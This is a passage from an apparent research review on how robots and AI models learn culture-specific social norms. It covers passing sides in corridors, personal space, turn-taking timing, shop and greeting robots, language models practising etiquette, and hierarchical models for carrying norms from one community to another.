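|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | One university | 7.3 | 4,892 | Right |
| United States | Three universities | 10.1 | 8,901 | Right |
| Japan | A science museum and a university | 16.2 | 26,417 | Left, less clearly |
| Singapore | One university | 10.0 | 31,848 | Left, less clearly |

Marpally and colleagues determined the passing side by taking every pair of moving people who came within 4 metres of each other and recording their positions at the closest point. In Germany and the United States, people overwhelmingly passed on the right. At the Japanese museum and in Singapore, they tended to pass on the left in open areas and wide corridors, but less so in narrow corridors. In all four countries, the usual passing side matches the side people drive on.

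The weaker pattern in Asia may reflect how and where it was measured, rather than people there caring less about the norm. The measure combines passing with overtaking and walking together. Two friends side by side count once on the left and once on the right, which pulls the result towards an even split, and a museum probably has many such pairs. These sites were also crowded, and people in crowds tend to follow the person in front. A narrow corridor (one or two people wide, by the researchers' definition) also leaves little choice of side.

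The robots' own recordings provide some evidence about cutting through groups. At the Japanese sites, operators walked with suitcase-shaped robots and pressed a button whenever they said "Excuse me". They often apologized when nobody was close to the robot, because they had made somebody change course early or had crossed the space between people who were interacting, or between people and something they were looking at. A robot that measured only distance would miss these disturbances. The apologies could help it learn to recognize them, because they mark when an operator felt that a norm had been broken.

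### A benchmark that mixes culture with everything else

Many navigation robots predict where people will go before planning a route. Marpally and colleagues took five such predictors, trained them on two older and much smaller collections of pedestrian recordings, and tested them on ACME. Each predictor saw 3.2 seconds of a person's path and made 20 guesses about the next 4.8 seconds. The error is the average distance between the person's true position and the best of the 20 guesses:

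| Predictor | Older recordings | ACME, everyone | ACME, moving people only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialGAN (2018) | 0.34 m | 0.40 m | 0.75 m |
| AgentFormer (2021) | 0.23 m | 0.30 m | 0.54 m |
| SGNet (2022) | 0.22 m | 0.39 m | 0.71 m |
| TUTR (2023) | 0.22 m | 0.31 m | 0.56 m |
| MoFlow (2025) | 0.21 m | 0.31 m | 0.54 m |

All five did worse on ACME. The last column gives the fairer comparison, because many people in ACME were standing still, which is easy to predict, while most people in the older recordings were walking. By that comparison, MoFlow's error rises from 0.21 to 0.54 metres.

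The predictors may have failed for reasons other than culture. The older recordings were mostly outdoors, while ACME includes a museum where visitors wander and stop at exhibits. Crowds were denser in Japan and Singapore than in Germany and the United States, and every German location was outdoors. Germany and Singapore each had only one overhead site, so any difference between those countries could equally be a difference between two campuses. Marpally and colleagues also report a single average error for all sites, so their results don't show whether the errors were as large in Bonn as in Singapore. If they were, the side on which people pass would be an unlikely explanation.

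The benchmark would barely detect a predictor that expected the wrong side in any case, because it counts only the best of 20 guesses. Suppose that a predictor gives a 90% chance that a person will pass on the right, and the person passes on the left. If the guesses are independent, the chance that at least one of them is on the left is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

so the predictor would usually get credit for a correct guess. A robot has to commit itself to one side, and this one would steer the wrong way.

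### How close is too close

The distance people keep from each other is a matter of degree, unlike the side they pass on. In *Preferred Interpersonal Distances* (2017), Sorokowska, Sorokowski and colleagues compared the preferences of 8,943 people in 42 countries. They found that preferences varied with age and gender, and that a region's temperature explained some of the variation. According to The Psychologist, women and older people tended to prefer more space. Also according to the magazine, participants said what they thought they would prefer, and nobody observed what they did.

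*Do Islanders Have a More Reactive Behavioral Immune System* describes a task in which participants looked at two figures at opposite ends of a scale from 0 to 220 centimetres, imagined being one of them, and marked how close the other could come before they felt uncomfortable. In Croatia, the average distance was 109 centimetres for a stranger, 90 for an acquaintance and 76 for someone close.

People within the same country differed considerably. The standard deviation for strangers in Croatia was 29 centimetres, so if the answers followed a bell curve, about a third of Croatians would want more than the general limit of 1.2 metres that Wang and colleagues suggest. Between countries, however, *Seat Choice in a Crowded Café* interprets the 42-country study as showing fairly strong agreement about strangers. A robot may therefore learn more from how a particular person reacts than from knowing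 that person's country. Preferences also change over time, and the distances people said they preferred grew by about half worldwide during the COVID-19 pandemic.

ACME's recordings suggest that a building's layout also affects how much space people leave around themselves. At the same site, people left less room at their sides in corridors than in open areas. In open areas, they left similar amounts of space in front of them in every country, with slightly less in Germany and slightly more in the United States. This comparison between countries is rough because it includes only encounters within 4 metres, which makes the averages more alike.

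None of these figures shows how close a robot may come. People may want more or less space from a robot than from a person, and this may depend on where they live. *Cultural Differences in how an Engagement-Seeking Robot should Approach a Group* therefore treats the appropriate approach as a question to study in different cultures. A care robot would also have to learn from people's reactions to robots, which are missing from recordings that show only pedestrians.

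### Trained in one country, tested in another

*Predicting Pedestrian Crossing Behavior in Germany and Japan* (Zhang, Sprenger and colleagues, 2024) tested directly whether walking norms transfer, by training a model of how people cross a road in one country and testing it in the other. The study did not involve a robot. In Saarbrücken and Tokyo, 60 people per city wore virtual-reality headsets and each crossed the same simulated street 60 times by walking across a room. This kept the layout and traffic speed constant, which was not possible in ACME.

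The Tokyo participants were more cautious. Where there was no zebra crossing, they waited a median of 12.7 seconds, compared with 9.5 in Saarbrücken. Zhang and colleagues trained neural networks on each group and tested them on people they had not seen:

| Prediction | Tested in Germany, trained there | Tested in Germany, trained in Japan | Tested in Japan, trained there | Tested in Japan, trained in Germany |
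|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in traffic that a person accepts (error) | 1.13 s | 1.10 s | 1.03 s | 1.07 s |
| Whether a person uses the zebra crossing (accuracy) | 93.7% | 91.3% | 94.5% | 91.7% |
| Path, judged before the person steps out (error) | 0.74 m | 0.74 m | 0.84 m | 1.21 m |
| Path, judged as the person steps out (error) | 0.45 m | 0.46 m | 0.48 m | 0.53 m |

Most of the models transferred well. For gaps, the Japanese model did slightly better in Germany than the German one. The German model clearly failed at predicting Japanese paths before people stepped out, with an error 0.37 metres larger than the local model's. Adding the distance to the zebra crossing and the positions of the cars at the moment of stepping out to the model's inputs reduced the difference to 0.05 metres. The groups therefore seem to have differed mainly in where and when they decided to cross, and much less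 in how they walked afterwards.

Training one model on data from both countries usually worked better than training a separate model for each. When paths were predicted in advance, pooling the data reduced a random forest model's average error from 0.79 to 0.73 metres. Adding the country each person was in as an input brought no further improvement, but sorting the crossings into three groups by the route people took reduced the error to 0.65 metres.

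Even this experiment does not fully isolate culture. It covered only one city per country, so a difference between Saarbrücken and Tokyo may not reflect a difference between Germany and Japan. Zhang and colleagues also give an example in which cars in the near lane come from the left, as they do in Germany. If the Tokyo participants saw the same traffic, the cars came from the side they were not used to, which could have made them more cautious.

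Success at predicting road crossings is also weak evidence that a model can predict the passing side. Caution varies by degree, so a model trained on both countries can predict an intermediate level and be nearly right in each. But if 90% of people pass on the right in one country and 90% on the left in another, pooling equal numbers of meetings gives an even split. The cost *c* is then zero, and the robot picks a side at random in both places.

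To test robots properly, researchers would need several sites in each country, with corridors of similar width, similar crowds and people on similar errands. They could then test three models in one Tokyo corridor: one trained in that corridor, one in another Japanese building and one in Germany. If these models picked the wrong side 10%, 15% and 60% of the time, respectively, changing the building would account for 5 percentage points and changing the country for another 45. The robots would also have to drive among people who could react to them and say afterwards whether they minded, because accurate prediction does not guarantee polite behaviour.

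Researchers could use ACME's existing recordings to test the effect of the passing side. Chen and colleagues sometimes mirrored their simulated paths during training so that their agents would discover the other convention sooner. Researchers could mirror the German recordings, train a model on them, and test it in Japan. If it did much better there than a model trained on the originals, the passing side would explain much of the difference between the two sets of recordings. If it did no better, they would need to consider other explanations, such as crowding, the museum or some other habit.

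## Learning turn-taking and politeness

Every few seconds, two people in conversation have to settle who speaks next. Interrupting is rude and a long silence can also give offence, so a machine that talks to people has to learn how long to wait. It can learn this from the hundreds of hours of conversation that researchers have recorded.

### The gap between turns

Stivers, Enfield and colleagues (2009), in *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation*, compared how quickly people answer each other in ten languages, from those of small indigenous communities to major world languages. They timed answers to yes-or-no questions in videos of everyday conversation, according to *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*. The average answer began 208 milliseconds after the question ended. Japanese speakers were the fastest, at 7 milliseconds, and Danish speakers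 the slowest, at 469. Speakers of all ten languages generally avoided talking over each other and leaving silences. In every language, people answered faster when confirming something and when the questioner was looking at them.

The differences between languages are therefore differences of degree, but Stivers and colleagues suggest that we are so sensitive to tempo that a small difference can make another community's way of talking seem fundamentally unlike our own. Levinson and Torreira (2015), in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, review evidence that gaps of 700 milliseconds or more tend to come before unwelcome answers, such as refusals. In one phone call, a man asks whether somebody will be in the office on Monday, hears two seconds of silence, and answers himself, "Probably not." Many spoken dialogue systems wait for about a second of silence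 before they reply, and a robot that did this would sound reluctant even when it was agreeing.

Other studies suggest that timing varies more than it did in the ten languages. *Expanded transition spaces* reports an average gap of 0.75 seconds after 62 questions in Garrwa, an Aboriginal language of northern Australia, but cautions that the methods differed. A later study of 24 languages, cited in *Human turn-taking development*, found an average gap between turns of 0.059 seconds.

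Timing also depends on who is talking and why. Extroverts overlap with their partners more often than introverts do, according to *"Dyadosyncrasy", Idiosyncrasy and Demographic Factors in Turn-Taking* (2025). In the *TurnBench* (2026) recordings, people who were chatting exchanged turns quickly and overlapped a lot, while people giving instructions took long turns with few interruptions. Timing differences between recordings in two languages may therefore come from what the speakers were doing at the time.

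### Predicting the next two seconds

People need at least 600 milliseconds to prepare even a single word, yet they usually leave gaps of only about 200 milliseconds between turns. Levinson and Torreira conclude that listeners predict when a turn will end and start preparing their reply before then. Machines can learn to make similar predictions.

*Multilingual Turn-taking Prediction Using Voice Activity Projection* (Inoue, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a neural network that takes in up to 20 seconds of a conversation, with each speaker on a separate channel. It divides the next two seconds into four periods and predicts whether each person will mostly be speaking or silent in each. With two people, there are 2⁸, or 256, possible patterns, and the network assigns a probability to each. Training then adjusts the network to give a higher probability to the pattern that actually occurred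 in the recording, so nobody has to label the recordings or state a rule. To predict who will speak next, the researchers add up each person's chances of speaking during the first 600 milliseconds and compare the totals.

They trained one model on 92.5 hours of English, one on the same amount of Mandarin, one on the same amount of Japanese, and a fourth on all three sets together. Whenever both people fell silent for more than a quarter of a second, the model had to predict whether the other person would take over or the same person would go on. In the English recordings, the same person went on 90% of the time, so a model could score 90% by always predicting that. The researchers therefore averaged the accuracy for the two outcomes, which gives such a model only 50%:

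| Training data | Tested on English | Tested on Mandarin | Tested on Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 79.6% | 68.6% | 59.4% |
| Mandarin | 65.3% | 84.5% | 59.7% |
| Japanese | 64.5% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| All three | 77.2% | 84.6% | 76.5% |

Models tested on a language they weren't trained on did 14 to 17 percentage points worse than the model trained on that language. The model trained on all three languages came within 2.5 points of each single-language model and beat the Japanese one, although it had three times as much training data as any of them.

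Pooling the languages works here, unlike with the passing side in corridors, because the model can identify the language from the audio. When the researchers added an output for naming the language, the model scored 99.99%. However, it may have been recognising the type of recording rather than the language, because the English and Mandarin conversations were phone calls, while the Japanese ones used an online conferencing system.

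The Japanese recordings also differed in content, as they show people playing travel agents and customers. Some of the failure to transfer to and from Japanese may therefore reflect the difference between chatting and booking a holiday. That difference cannot explain all the transfer failures, since the English and Mandarin models also did badly on each other's phone calls.

### Sounding finished

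Sharon, Hacioglu and Stolcke (2026), in *Towards Multilingual End-of-Turn Detection using Frozen Speech Encoders*, avoided much of this problem by taking their English, Spanish, German, Mandarin and Japanese data from a single family of telephone recordings. They left Whisper, a speech recognition model already trained on many languages, unchanged and trained only a small classifier on its output to detect the end of a turn.

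To test a classifier, the researchers measured how often it gave a higher score to a random moment at the end of a turn than to a random moment in the middle of one. Guessing would give 50%. The classifiers averaged about 89% in the language they had learned from and 87% in the others. The researchers had expected Mandarin and Japanese to be harder, because these languages use pitch to distinguish words and might use it less to mark the end of a turn. Mandarin transferred about as well as the rest, and Japanese was only slightly harder. Training on a few hours of recordings from the new language removed most of the remaining difference.

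The two teams asked different questions, so this result does not necessarily contradict the earlier one. Sharon and colleagues counted a turn as finished if the speaker paused for more than half a second, even if the same person then went on. Inoue and colleagues used their model to distinguish those pauses from changes of speaker. People may sound much the same everywhere when they finish a phrase, while whether the listener then speaks may depend more on the community or the kind of conversation. The 2026 study also left out turns that ended in overlapping talk, where customs about interrupting would be most visible. These made up about 40% of turns in English and 55% in Japanese.

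Cues in the words seem to transfer between languages less well than cues in the sound. *TurnTurk-GPT* (2026) predicts the end of a turn from Turkish text better than a widely used multilingual detector. The useful information is in the suffixes of the last word. When the researchers processed the text with software designed for English, which splits these suffixes, accuracy fell almost to chance.

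Many of these models also assume that only two people are talking. *Triadic Multi-party Voice Activity Projection for Turn-taking in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2025) extends Inoue and colleagues' method to three speakers, but group conversations often include more.

### The price of an interruption

A robot that can predict the end of a turn still has to decide how sure it should be before it speaks. Suppose that a resident pauses and the robot thinks she has finished with probability *p*. If it speaks and she has not finished, it interrupts her, at a cost *i*. If it waits and she has finished, it leaves an awkward silence, at a cost *s*. Speaking is the better choice when

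(1 − *p*) × *i* < *p* × *s*

or, rearranged, when

*p* > *i* / (*i* + *s*)

In a community that minds interruptions and silences equally, the robot should speak once it is more than 50% sure that the other person has finished. Where people mind an interruption four times as much as a silence, it should wait until it is 80% sure.

Recordings of talk are good evidence about *p*, but they show how much people mind interruptions and delays only indirectly, through how long people choose to wait. Reactions to interruptions would be clearer evidence. Sharon and colleagues let the detector fire too early 5% of the time in every language. A threshold chosen in one language gave false alarm rates between 3.5% and 6.5% in the others. This consistency is useful for engineers, but it does not mean that people everywhere would accept a machine that interrupts one turn in twenty.

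### A camera shop in a laboratory

A polite shop assistant has to know when to approach a customer, what to say and when to leave them alone. *Data-Driven HRI* (Liu, 2017) describes how a robot learned a whole service encounter from recordings of people. Liu did the work in Japan with Dylan Glas, Takayuki Kanda and Hiroshi Ishiguro.

Members of the laboratory acted out 178 visits to a shop with three cameras on display. Ceiling sensors tracked where people stood, and mobile phones transcribed their speech. A program sorted the shopkeepers' remarks into 166 groups of similar wording, and their movements into a few standard positions, such as standing beside a customer to present a camera. It then learned which of 467 actions was most likely to follow what the customer had just said and done. It also recorded how long shopkeepers took to respond, so the robot could wait about as long.

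Seventeen people visited the robot's shop as customers. They also tried a simpler version of the robot, which replayed whatever a shopkeeper had done at the most similar recorded moment. They rated the first version higher on all five questions, including how socially appropriate it was. An assessor who did not know which version was which judged 84% of the first version's actions acceptable (1,080 of 1,281).

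The robot also picked up the shopkeepers' manners. It used slang such as "600 bucks" because one of them did. It waited at the counter when a customer came in because Liu had asked the shopkeepers to look busy and approach only when appropriate. In a second study, a robot learned from a more forward shopkeeper, partly by identifying moments when customers gave up their turn. It became more forward too. The method can therefore reproduce different styles of service, so a shop could presumably teach a robot its own style.

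Some of the robot's mistakes involved politeness. It sometimes called women "sir", because nothing in its input distinguished women from men. It kept offering help to customers who had asked to be left alone, because it did not remember what they had said earlier. Customers had usually said "excuse me" to call a human shopkeeper over, but they asked the robot questions from across the room. It sometimes failed to answer, because nobody had done that in the recordings.

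In their summary on the website Robohub, the researchers write that "no designer or programmer was needed", which is true of the individual remarks and responses. But they took the standard positions from earlier studies of how people stand together. They also told the shopkeepers how to behave, so the robot's reserve at the counter came from an instruction, not from the custom of a real shop.

The researchers also did not try the robot in another culture. Although the experiment took place in Japan, everybody spoke English, and the 17 customers came from the Americas, Europe and Russia. These customers rated the robot as fairly polite when it imitated English-speaking colleagues. The experiment did not test how Japanese customers would judge it, or whether recordings from a Japanese shop would produce a robot that suits Japan.

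Pointing at people can also be rude. In a third study, Liu observed how people point at others and built a model that balances being understood against being socially appropriate. People thought a robot using this model was more polite than one designed only to be understood.

Later projects have looked for better demonstrations than recordings of pairs of people. Ravishankar, Doering and Kanda, in *Analysis of Robot Errors in Social Imitation Learning*, point out that robots make mistakes that people do not, so recordings of people don't show how to recover from them. One solution is to record a robot while a person controls it. *Autonomous Human-Robot Interaction via Operator Imitation* (2025) does this because human movements are hard to translate to a robot's body. For *Breaking the 15% Barrier* (2026), an operator served customers in a real shop through a small humanoid robot. Customers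 in such recordings react to a robot, which removes one difference between training and use. But the data accumulate slowly, since people talked to the robot for less than two of the 32 hours it was in the shop.

### Greetings from a script and from a badge

A robot can learn simple forms of politeness, such as greeting an elder, by watching people. *AIR-Act2Act* (2020) is a collection of 5,000 short encounters recorded in an apartment and a centre for older people. In one of its ten scenarios, an elderly person comes through the door and a partner playing a robot bows. *Nonverbal Social Behavior Generation for Social Robots Using End-to-End Learning* (2022) used seven of the scenarios to teach a robot to bow, shake hands and hug, among other things. The robot learned from these recordings how and when to move. It did not have to work out that a bow was the right greeting, because the bow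 was scripted.

*S.E.A.G.R* (Hussain, Bhura and colleagues, 2026) uses a lookup table instead of learning. Its greeting robot reads a visitor's badge, finds the nationality the visitor registered, and looks up the matching greeting. A Japanese visitor gets a bow, an Indian visitor a namaste, a German visitor an invitation to shake hands and a Nigerian visitor a nod. If the robot cannot match the badge, it nods and says hello. It does not guess anyone's culture from their appearance. It does read facial expressions, and if a visitor looks stressed, it reduces the size and duration of the gesture to 65%, which leaves the speed unchanged.

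The table works for the first visitor of the day, and anyone can inspect and correct it. But it has only one entry per nationality, so the robot bows the same way to a Japanese teenager and a Japanese grandmother. The table also would not change however many greetings the robot watched. Hussain and colleagues have not yet tested the robot with visitors. They acknowledge that people may find a bow from a machine patronising, and plan to let visitors choose how it greets them.

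### Practising etiquette in five countries

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about customs such as bowing and exchanging business cards. Liu, Reichart and Korhonen (2026), in *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions*, asked whether these models can also learn norms from the conversations they take part in. They had Gemini, Google's language model, write 1,264 scenarios based on existing collections of cultural norms, set in China (114), France (216), Japan (359), New Zealand (333) and Saudi Arabia (242).

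In each scenario, the learner tries to get something from a local person, such as a freight contract from a logistics director in New Zealand. A larger language model, Gemma4-31B, plays the local. It is given a list of norms, such as being clear about one's intentions and not reopening a deal after agreeing to it, and must refuse the request unless the learner observes all of them. It may turn cold or change the subject, but it must not explain what went wrong. Each conversation lasts at most four turns. Gemma4-31B then judges the conversation and gives the learner a reputation score of 1 if it showed every norm, 0 if it showed only some, and −1 if it broke any.

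The learners were six small models with roughly two to eight billion parameters. The researchers compared their ordinary behaviour with three aids:

| Aid | What the learner does | Best model's average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Replies as usual | 0.13 |
| Reasoning | Thinks for one sentence before each reply | 0.13 |
| Memory of the person | Updates its idea of what the local believes and wants at every turn | 0.25 |
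| Memory of norms | Writes down general norms after each conversation, using the transcript and the score | 0.34 |

The learner practised 50 scenarios per country, three times each. The scores for the two kinds of memory are averages over the second and third attempts. A score of 0.34 could mean that the learner followed every norm in 50% of conversations, broke one in 16% and fell in between in the rest.

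Memory of norms was the only aid that helped all six models significantly. Five of them started with scores below zero, and only three of those five ended above it. A model with 32 billion parameters improved from 0.18 to 0.31, so the benefit is not limited to very small models. Memory of the person made both Llama models worse. The researchers think updating this memory at every turn amplifies noise, which is plausible, since a single cool reply could mean many things.

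The best model, Gemma4-E4B, improved in every country:

| Country | Without memory | With memory of norms |
|---|---|---|
| China | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| France | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Japan | −0.05 | 0.23 |
| New Zealand | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| Saudi Arabia | 0.15 | 0.35 |

All the models did best in New Zealand, and they generally did worst in China and Japan. Liu and colleagues suspect biases in the training data. Some scenarios may also have been harder than others. Those from one collection of norms test a single norm, while the published example from the other tests three, and the learner must show all three to score 1. A learner with a 70% chance of showing each norm would show all three only about 34% of the time (0.7³). Comparing countries on scenarios with equal numbers of norms would show how much this affects the results.

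Much of the improvement came from practising the same scenarios. Before each repeat, the learner read its notes on that scenario and on the most similar one. To test transfer within a community, the researchers gave two models their notes from one set of scenarios and tried them on new scenarios in the same country. Gemma4-E4B, the best model, gained 0.12 points, more than half of the 0.21 it gained on the scenarios it had practised. Qwen3-8B gained 0.06, compared with 0.18 on practised scenarios. Memory also helped in other languages, raising Gemma4-E4B's average from 0.12 to 0.33 when it held the conversations in Chinese, French, Japanese and Arabic.

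### Recalling or inferring

These scores depend heavily on Gemma4-31B, which played the local, graded the conversation and supplied the score that the learner studied afterwards. A learner could raise its score by adapting to what this model tends to reward. Human evaluators accepted 55 of the 60 verdicts they checked, and another language model found that the local had revealed a norm in 5 of 60 successful conversations. These checks make it unlikely that the scores are meaningless, but no person from the five countries talked to the learners, so it is unclear whether people would notice the gains in a real meeting.

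The scenarios also represent each country as a single culture and cover only part of life there. People from those countries found 96 of 100 sampled scenarios plausible and 90 free of stereotypes. But many of the norms concern business, and about 90% of the local characters are between 25 and 54. Fewer than 1% are 65 or older, so a robot in a care home could learn little from them about how to address residents.

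The models may not have inferred the norms at all. The local's name and the setting usually reveal the country, so a model that has read about Japanese business cards may describe what it already knew rather than what it had just observed. The models' notes were closer in meaning to the true norms than chance would predict, but they were often vague. In one Japanese scenario, the norm was that the host gives a short welcome speech before discussing business. The model wrote that respecting the host's pace matters more than being eager to take the initiative. This advice suits almost any meeting, and a model could write it without having noticed the speech.

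The researchers tested this possibility with 15 scenarios based on reversed norms. One required the learner to respect children instead of seniors in all situations, and another expected customers to be rude. The local was called "Agent 12345" and had no stated culture. Without memory, Gemma4-E4B scored −0.42, as one would expect from a model that relied on ordinary manners. With memory of norms, it scored −0.03.

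This gain of 0.39 is larger than the gain on real norms. Recalled etiquette cannot easily explain it, since following ordinary etiquette was the mistake, so the model evidently learned something from its conversations. It still broke norms about as often as it fully observed them. Its scores tended to rise with each attempt, but with so few scenarios the trend was not statistically significant.

A reversed norm is also easier to find than one with no familiar counterpart, such as *NormGym*'s zigzag queue, because a learner that fails with courtesy can try the opposite. For a stricter test, the researchers could invent norms with many equally likely versions, such as which of six topics a visitor must mention first, and hide the score so that the learner had only the local's reactions to go on. They could then test whether the learner's notes help in new scenarios with the same norms, where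 neither recalled etiquette nor memory of a particular conversation would be enough.

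## From one community to another

Suppose the care robot has learned the seating rules in Mark's dining room and then moves to another home. It could bring a norm (leave Mark's chair free), a feature (whether a chair is somebody's regular place), or a method of learning (watch several meals to see who sits where and who objects). In the new home, the norm is useless, the feature is probably useful, and the method works even if people there sit anywhere.

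Norms are likely to transfer when people nearly everywhere share the preference behind them. For example, in all seven societies that Blake and colleagues studied, children came to reject getting less than their partner. When several solutions work equally well, such as passing on the left or on the right, one community's norm is only a guess at what the next community does.

Features should transfer more widely, because communities with different rules often pay attention to the same things. A robot has to know which side an oncoming person is on in both Germany and Singapore, although it should respond in opposite ways. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues rely on this by learning what a value means once, then learning only the weights for each new person. But a feature that works in one community can be wrong for another. If one community defines elders by age and another by their position in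 the family, a robot that measures age will greet the wrong people in the second.

The method of learning norms should transfer furthest, because people in most communities react when somebody breaks a rule. However, there is little evidence that current machines have a transferable method. *NormGym* tested each fine-tuned model only on the family of norms it had trained on, so a model trained on norms about doors was never tested on norms about queues. Liu and colleagues tested their models' notes on new scenarios in the same country, but not in a different one. They also found that larger and smaller models from the same family mostly wrote notes that were about equally close to the true norms, although the larger models usually behaved better. Working out a norm and acting on it therefore seem to be separate skills, and a machine entering a new community would need both.

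### How much to trust the first few people

A robot or AI agent that has observed several communities can learn what they have in common and how much they differ. Statisticians call a model that does this hierarchical, because it describes people within communities and communities within a wider population. The agent uses what it learned in earlier communities as its prior for the next one.

Suppose that it wants to estimate how many onions people in a new community share per soup in the cooking game. Let *τ* be the standard deviation between community averages, and *σ* the standard deviation between people in the same community. If both follow bell curves and the newcomer has observed *n* people, the best estimate is

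estimate = *k* × average of the people observed + (1 − *k*) × average of earlier communities

where the weight *k* is

*k* = *τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²/*n*)

The term *σ*²/*n* measures how far a sample of *n* people is likely to be from the community's true average. It shrinks as the newcomer sees more people, so their behaviour gradually replaces the prior. Suppose that *τ* is 0.07, that earlier communities shared 0.19 onions on average, and that the people observed in the new one share 0.40:

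| People observed | Weight if people vary by 0.24 | Estimate | Weight if people vary by 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 0.21 | 66% |
| 5 | 30% | 0.25 | 91% |
| 12 | 51% | 0.30 | 96% |
| 50 | 81% | 0.36 | 99% |

The last column shows why a norm can be quicker to learn than a personal preference. If everybody in a community does nearly the same thing, you can learn most of the norm by watching one person. Tan and Ong argue similarly that people can manage in an unfamiliar place because they assume that norms are shared, so they don't have to work out every stranger's preferences. They suggest testing this in an environment so alien that participants have no idea what its norms might be.

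The weights are only as accurate as the estimate of *τ*. That estimate, 0.07, is the standard deviation of two averages, 0.14 and 0.24, from the White and Latino players in Oliveira and colleagues' study. With only two groups, a standard 95% interval for *τ* runs from 0.03 to more than 2, so the right weight after five people could be anything from 8% to almost 100%. If eight communities had given the same 0.07, the interval would run from about 0.05 to 0.14, and the weight from 16% to 64%. Recording thousands more players from the same two groups would hardly help, because the newcomer needs to see more communities.

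A bell curve is also the wrong shape for some norms. If 90% of people pass on the right in half of all communities and on the left in the rest, an average describes none of them. A better model would learn that communities come in two kinds. A newcomer that knew this would be 90% sure of the local side after seeing one pair pass, and almost 99% sure after a second pair did the same. Its old habit might be wrong in the new place, but it would need to watch far less because it knew there were two possible habits.

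### Learning from several groups at once

*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) applies a hierarchical model to the Moral Machine, a website where visitors choose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should save. In the model, each choice depends on weights for 18 features, such as being old, being a doctor or crossing on a red light. The model treats a person's weights as drawn from a bell curve around the group's average, and it also learns which weights go together. If people who put a high value on infants tend to do the same for pregnant women, the model can use one answer about infants to estimate a person's weights for both.

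To test the model, the researchers took samples of 4 to 128 visitors, trained it on each visitor's first eight answers and used it to predict the other five. Predictions improved as the sample grew, because each additional visitor improved the model's estimate of what people in general are like. A version that treated visitors as unrelated did not improve with a larger sample. Kim and colleagues treated each sample as a single group, so the test shows the benefit of pooling people but not of moving between cultures. The data are also answers to imaginary dilemmas rather than observed behavior.

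Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, brought the same idea to IRL. Their simplest algorithm works as follows:

1. Guess a distribution from which all the demonstrators' reward functions might come.
2. Draw a reward function for each demonstrator from that distribution, along with a number for how consistently the demonstrator follows it.
3. Calculate how probable the recorded actions would then be.
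4. Repeat many times, and average the guesses, giving more weight to those that made the recordings more probable.

They tested a related but more efficient algorithm on randomly generated tasks, with one 50-step demonstration for each. It found better policies than an earlier method that assumed a single reward function behind all the demonstrations. Its advantage grew with the number of tasks, while the earlier method slowly got worse as it fitted one reward to more goals. The demonstrators were simulated, and their rewards really did come from one shared distribution, which may not be true of real communities.

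Other methods sort demonstrators into groups without fixing the number of groups in advance. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes one that uses a Dirichlet process, a prior that always gives some probability to a new group. Suppose a robot has worked in nine homes, and residents kept their own chairs in six and sat anywhere in three. With a typical setting, this prior gives a 60% chance that the tenth home is like the six, 30% that it is like the three, and 10% that it is unlike any of them. According to *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Choi and Kim's version can then use what it learned from earlier demonstrations to quickly estimate the reward behind a new one, as a robot entering a new home needs to do.

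Sorting people into types may not be the best approach. In *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), people predicted the choices of artificial agents whose preferences the researchers had fixed. A model that adjusted its estimates along a continuous scale described their predictions better than one that assigned agents to types. A robot may do best using types for conventions, such as which side to pass on, and a scale for matters of degree, such as generosity.

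### What a group average says about a person

Even a perfect estimate of a group's average may not help much in predicting what one member will do. The White and Latino players' averages differ by 0.10 onions per soup. The reported statistics imply a standard deviation of about 0.24 within each group, so the averages are about 0.4 standard deviations apart. If sharing followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen Latino player would share more than a randomly chosen White player about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups were identical.

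This is a rough figure, because the number of onions shared can't go below zero and many players probably shared none. A player's group accounts for about 4% of the variation in sharing, so an agent that predicted sharing from the group alone would make nearly the same errors as one with no information about the player.

Watching the person helps much more. The same formula applies to an individual, with the group's average as the prior. Suppose that a person's sharing varies by 0.30 from one round to the next. The robot should then give that person's own behaviour 39% of the weight after one round and 76% after five. A robot that started with the wrong group's average would be off by 0.10, but only about 0.02 of that error would remain after five rounds.

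Nationality may also be the wrong grouping to start from. In *Cultural Values, but not Nationality, Predict Social Inclusion of Robots*, Marchesi, Roselli and Wykowska (2021) had 57 British and 58 Chinese players throw a virtual ball to either a man or a humanoid robot called iCub. Before the game, the players filled in a questionnaire on collectivism, meaning loyalty to one's group and its norms. In both countries, players who scored higher on collectivism threw to the robot more often.

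The effect was small. One more point on the collectivism scale would raise a player's share of throws to the robot from 50% to about 54%. The researchers also discarded 43% of the throws because players had made them within a tenth of a second, too fast to be reacting to the signal. Nationality did matter on other measures. Chinese players who credited robots with more of a mind threw to iCub less often, while British players showed no such pattern. The Chinese players also saw the man and the robot as less close to each other than the British players did. The title is therefore too sweeping, but the study is a reasonable warning against inferring a person's values from their nationality.

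In *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*, Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026) contrast this result with an experiment in which people in the United States and China had different expectations of how much initiative a robot should take. In their own survey, 298 caregivers in the United States, Mexico and Chile judged four kinds of care robot. Caregivers in all three countries were generally favourable, especially towards robots that carry supplies or do heavy work. They shared many concerns but ranked them differently. A robot's purpose may therefore matter as much as where it works. Evidence from real encounters is scarce. When Cirasa and Conti (2025) reviewed research on culture and trust in robots, only seven of 104 articles met their criteria, and none of those seven involved people meeting a physical robot.

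### Care robots that started from a national profile

In *The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial*, Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues (2021) gave residents of eight care homes in England and one in Japan up to 18 hours over two weeks with Pepper, a humanoid robot about four feet tall. The robot talked with them, played music and videos, and helped them call their families.

The researchers had written a body of knowledge for each of the English, Indian and Japanese cultures. One version of the robot knew which culture a resident identified with. It might wave to an English resident and bring up football or the Second World War. In the second week, it adapted to what the resident had told it. It also extended what it learned to related topics, so if a resident liked sumo wrestling, it would treat other aspects of Japanese culture as possible interests. The other version started from a smaller,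 generic body of knowledge. It might bow to an English resident and ask about Bollywood films. It also adapted to the resident in the second week, but did not extend what it learned to related topics.

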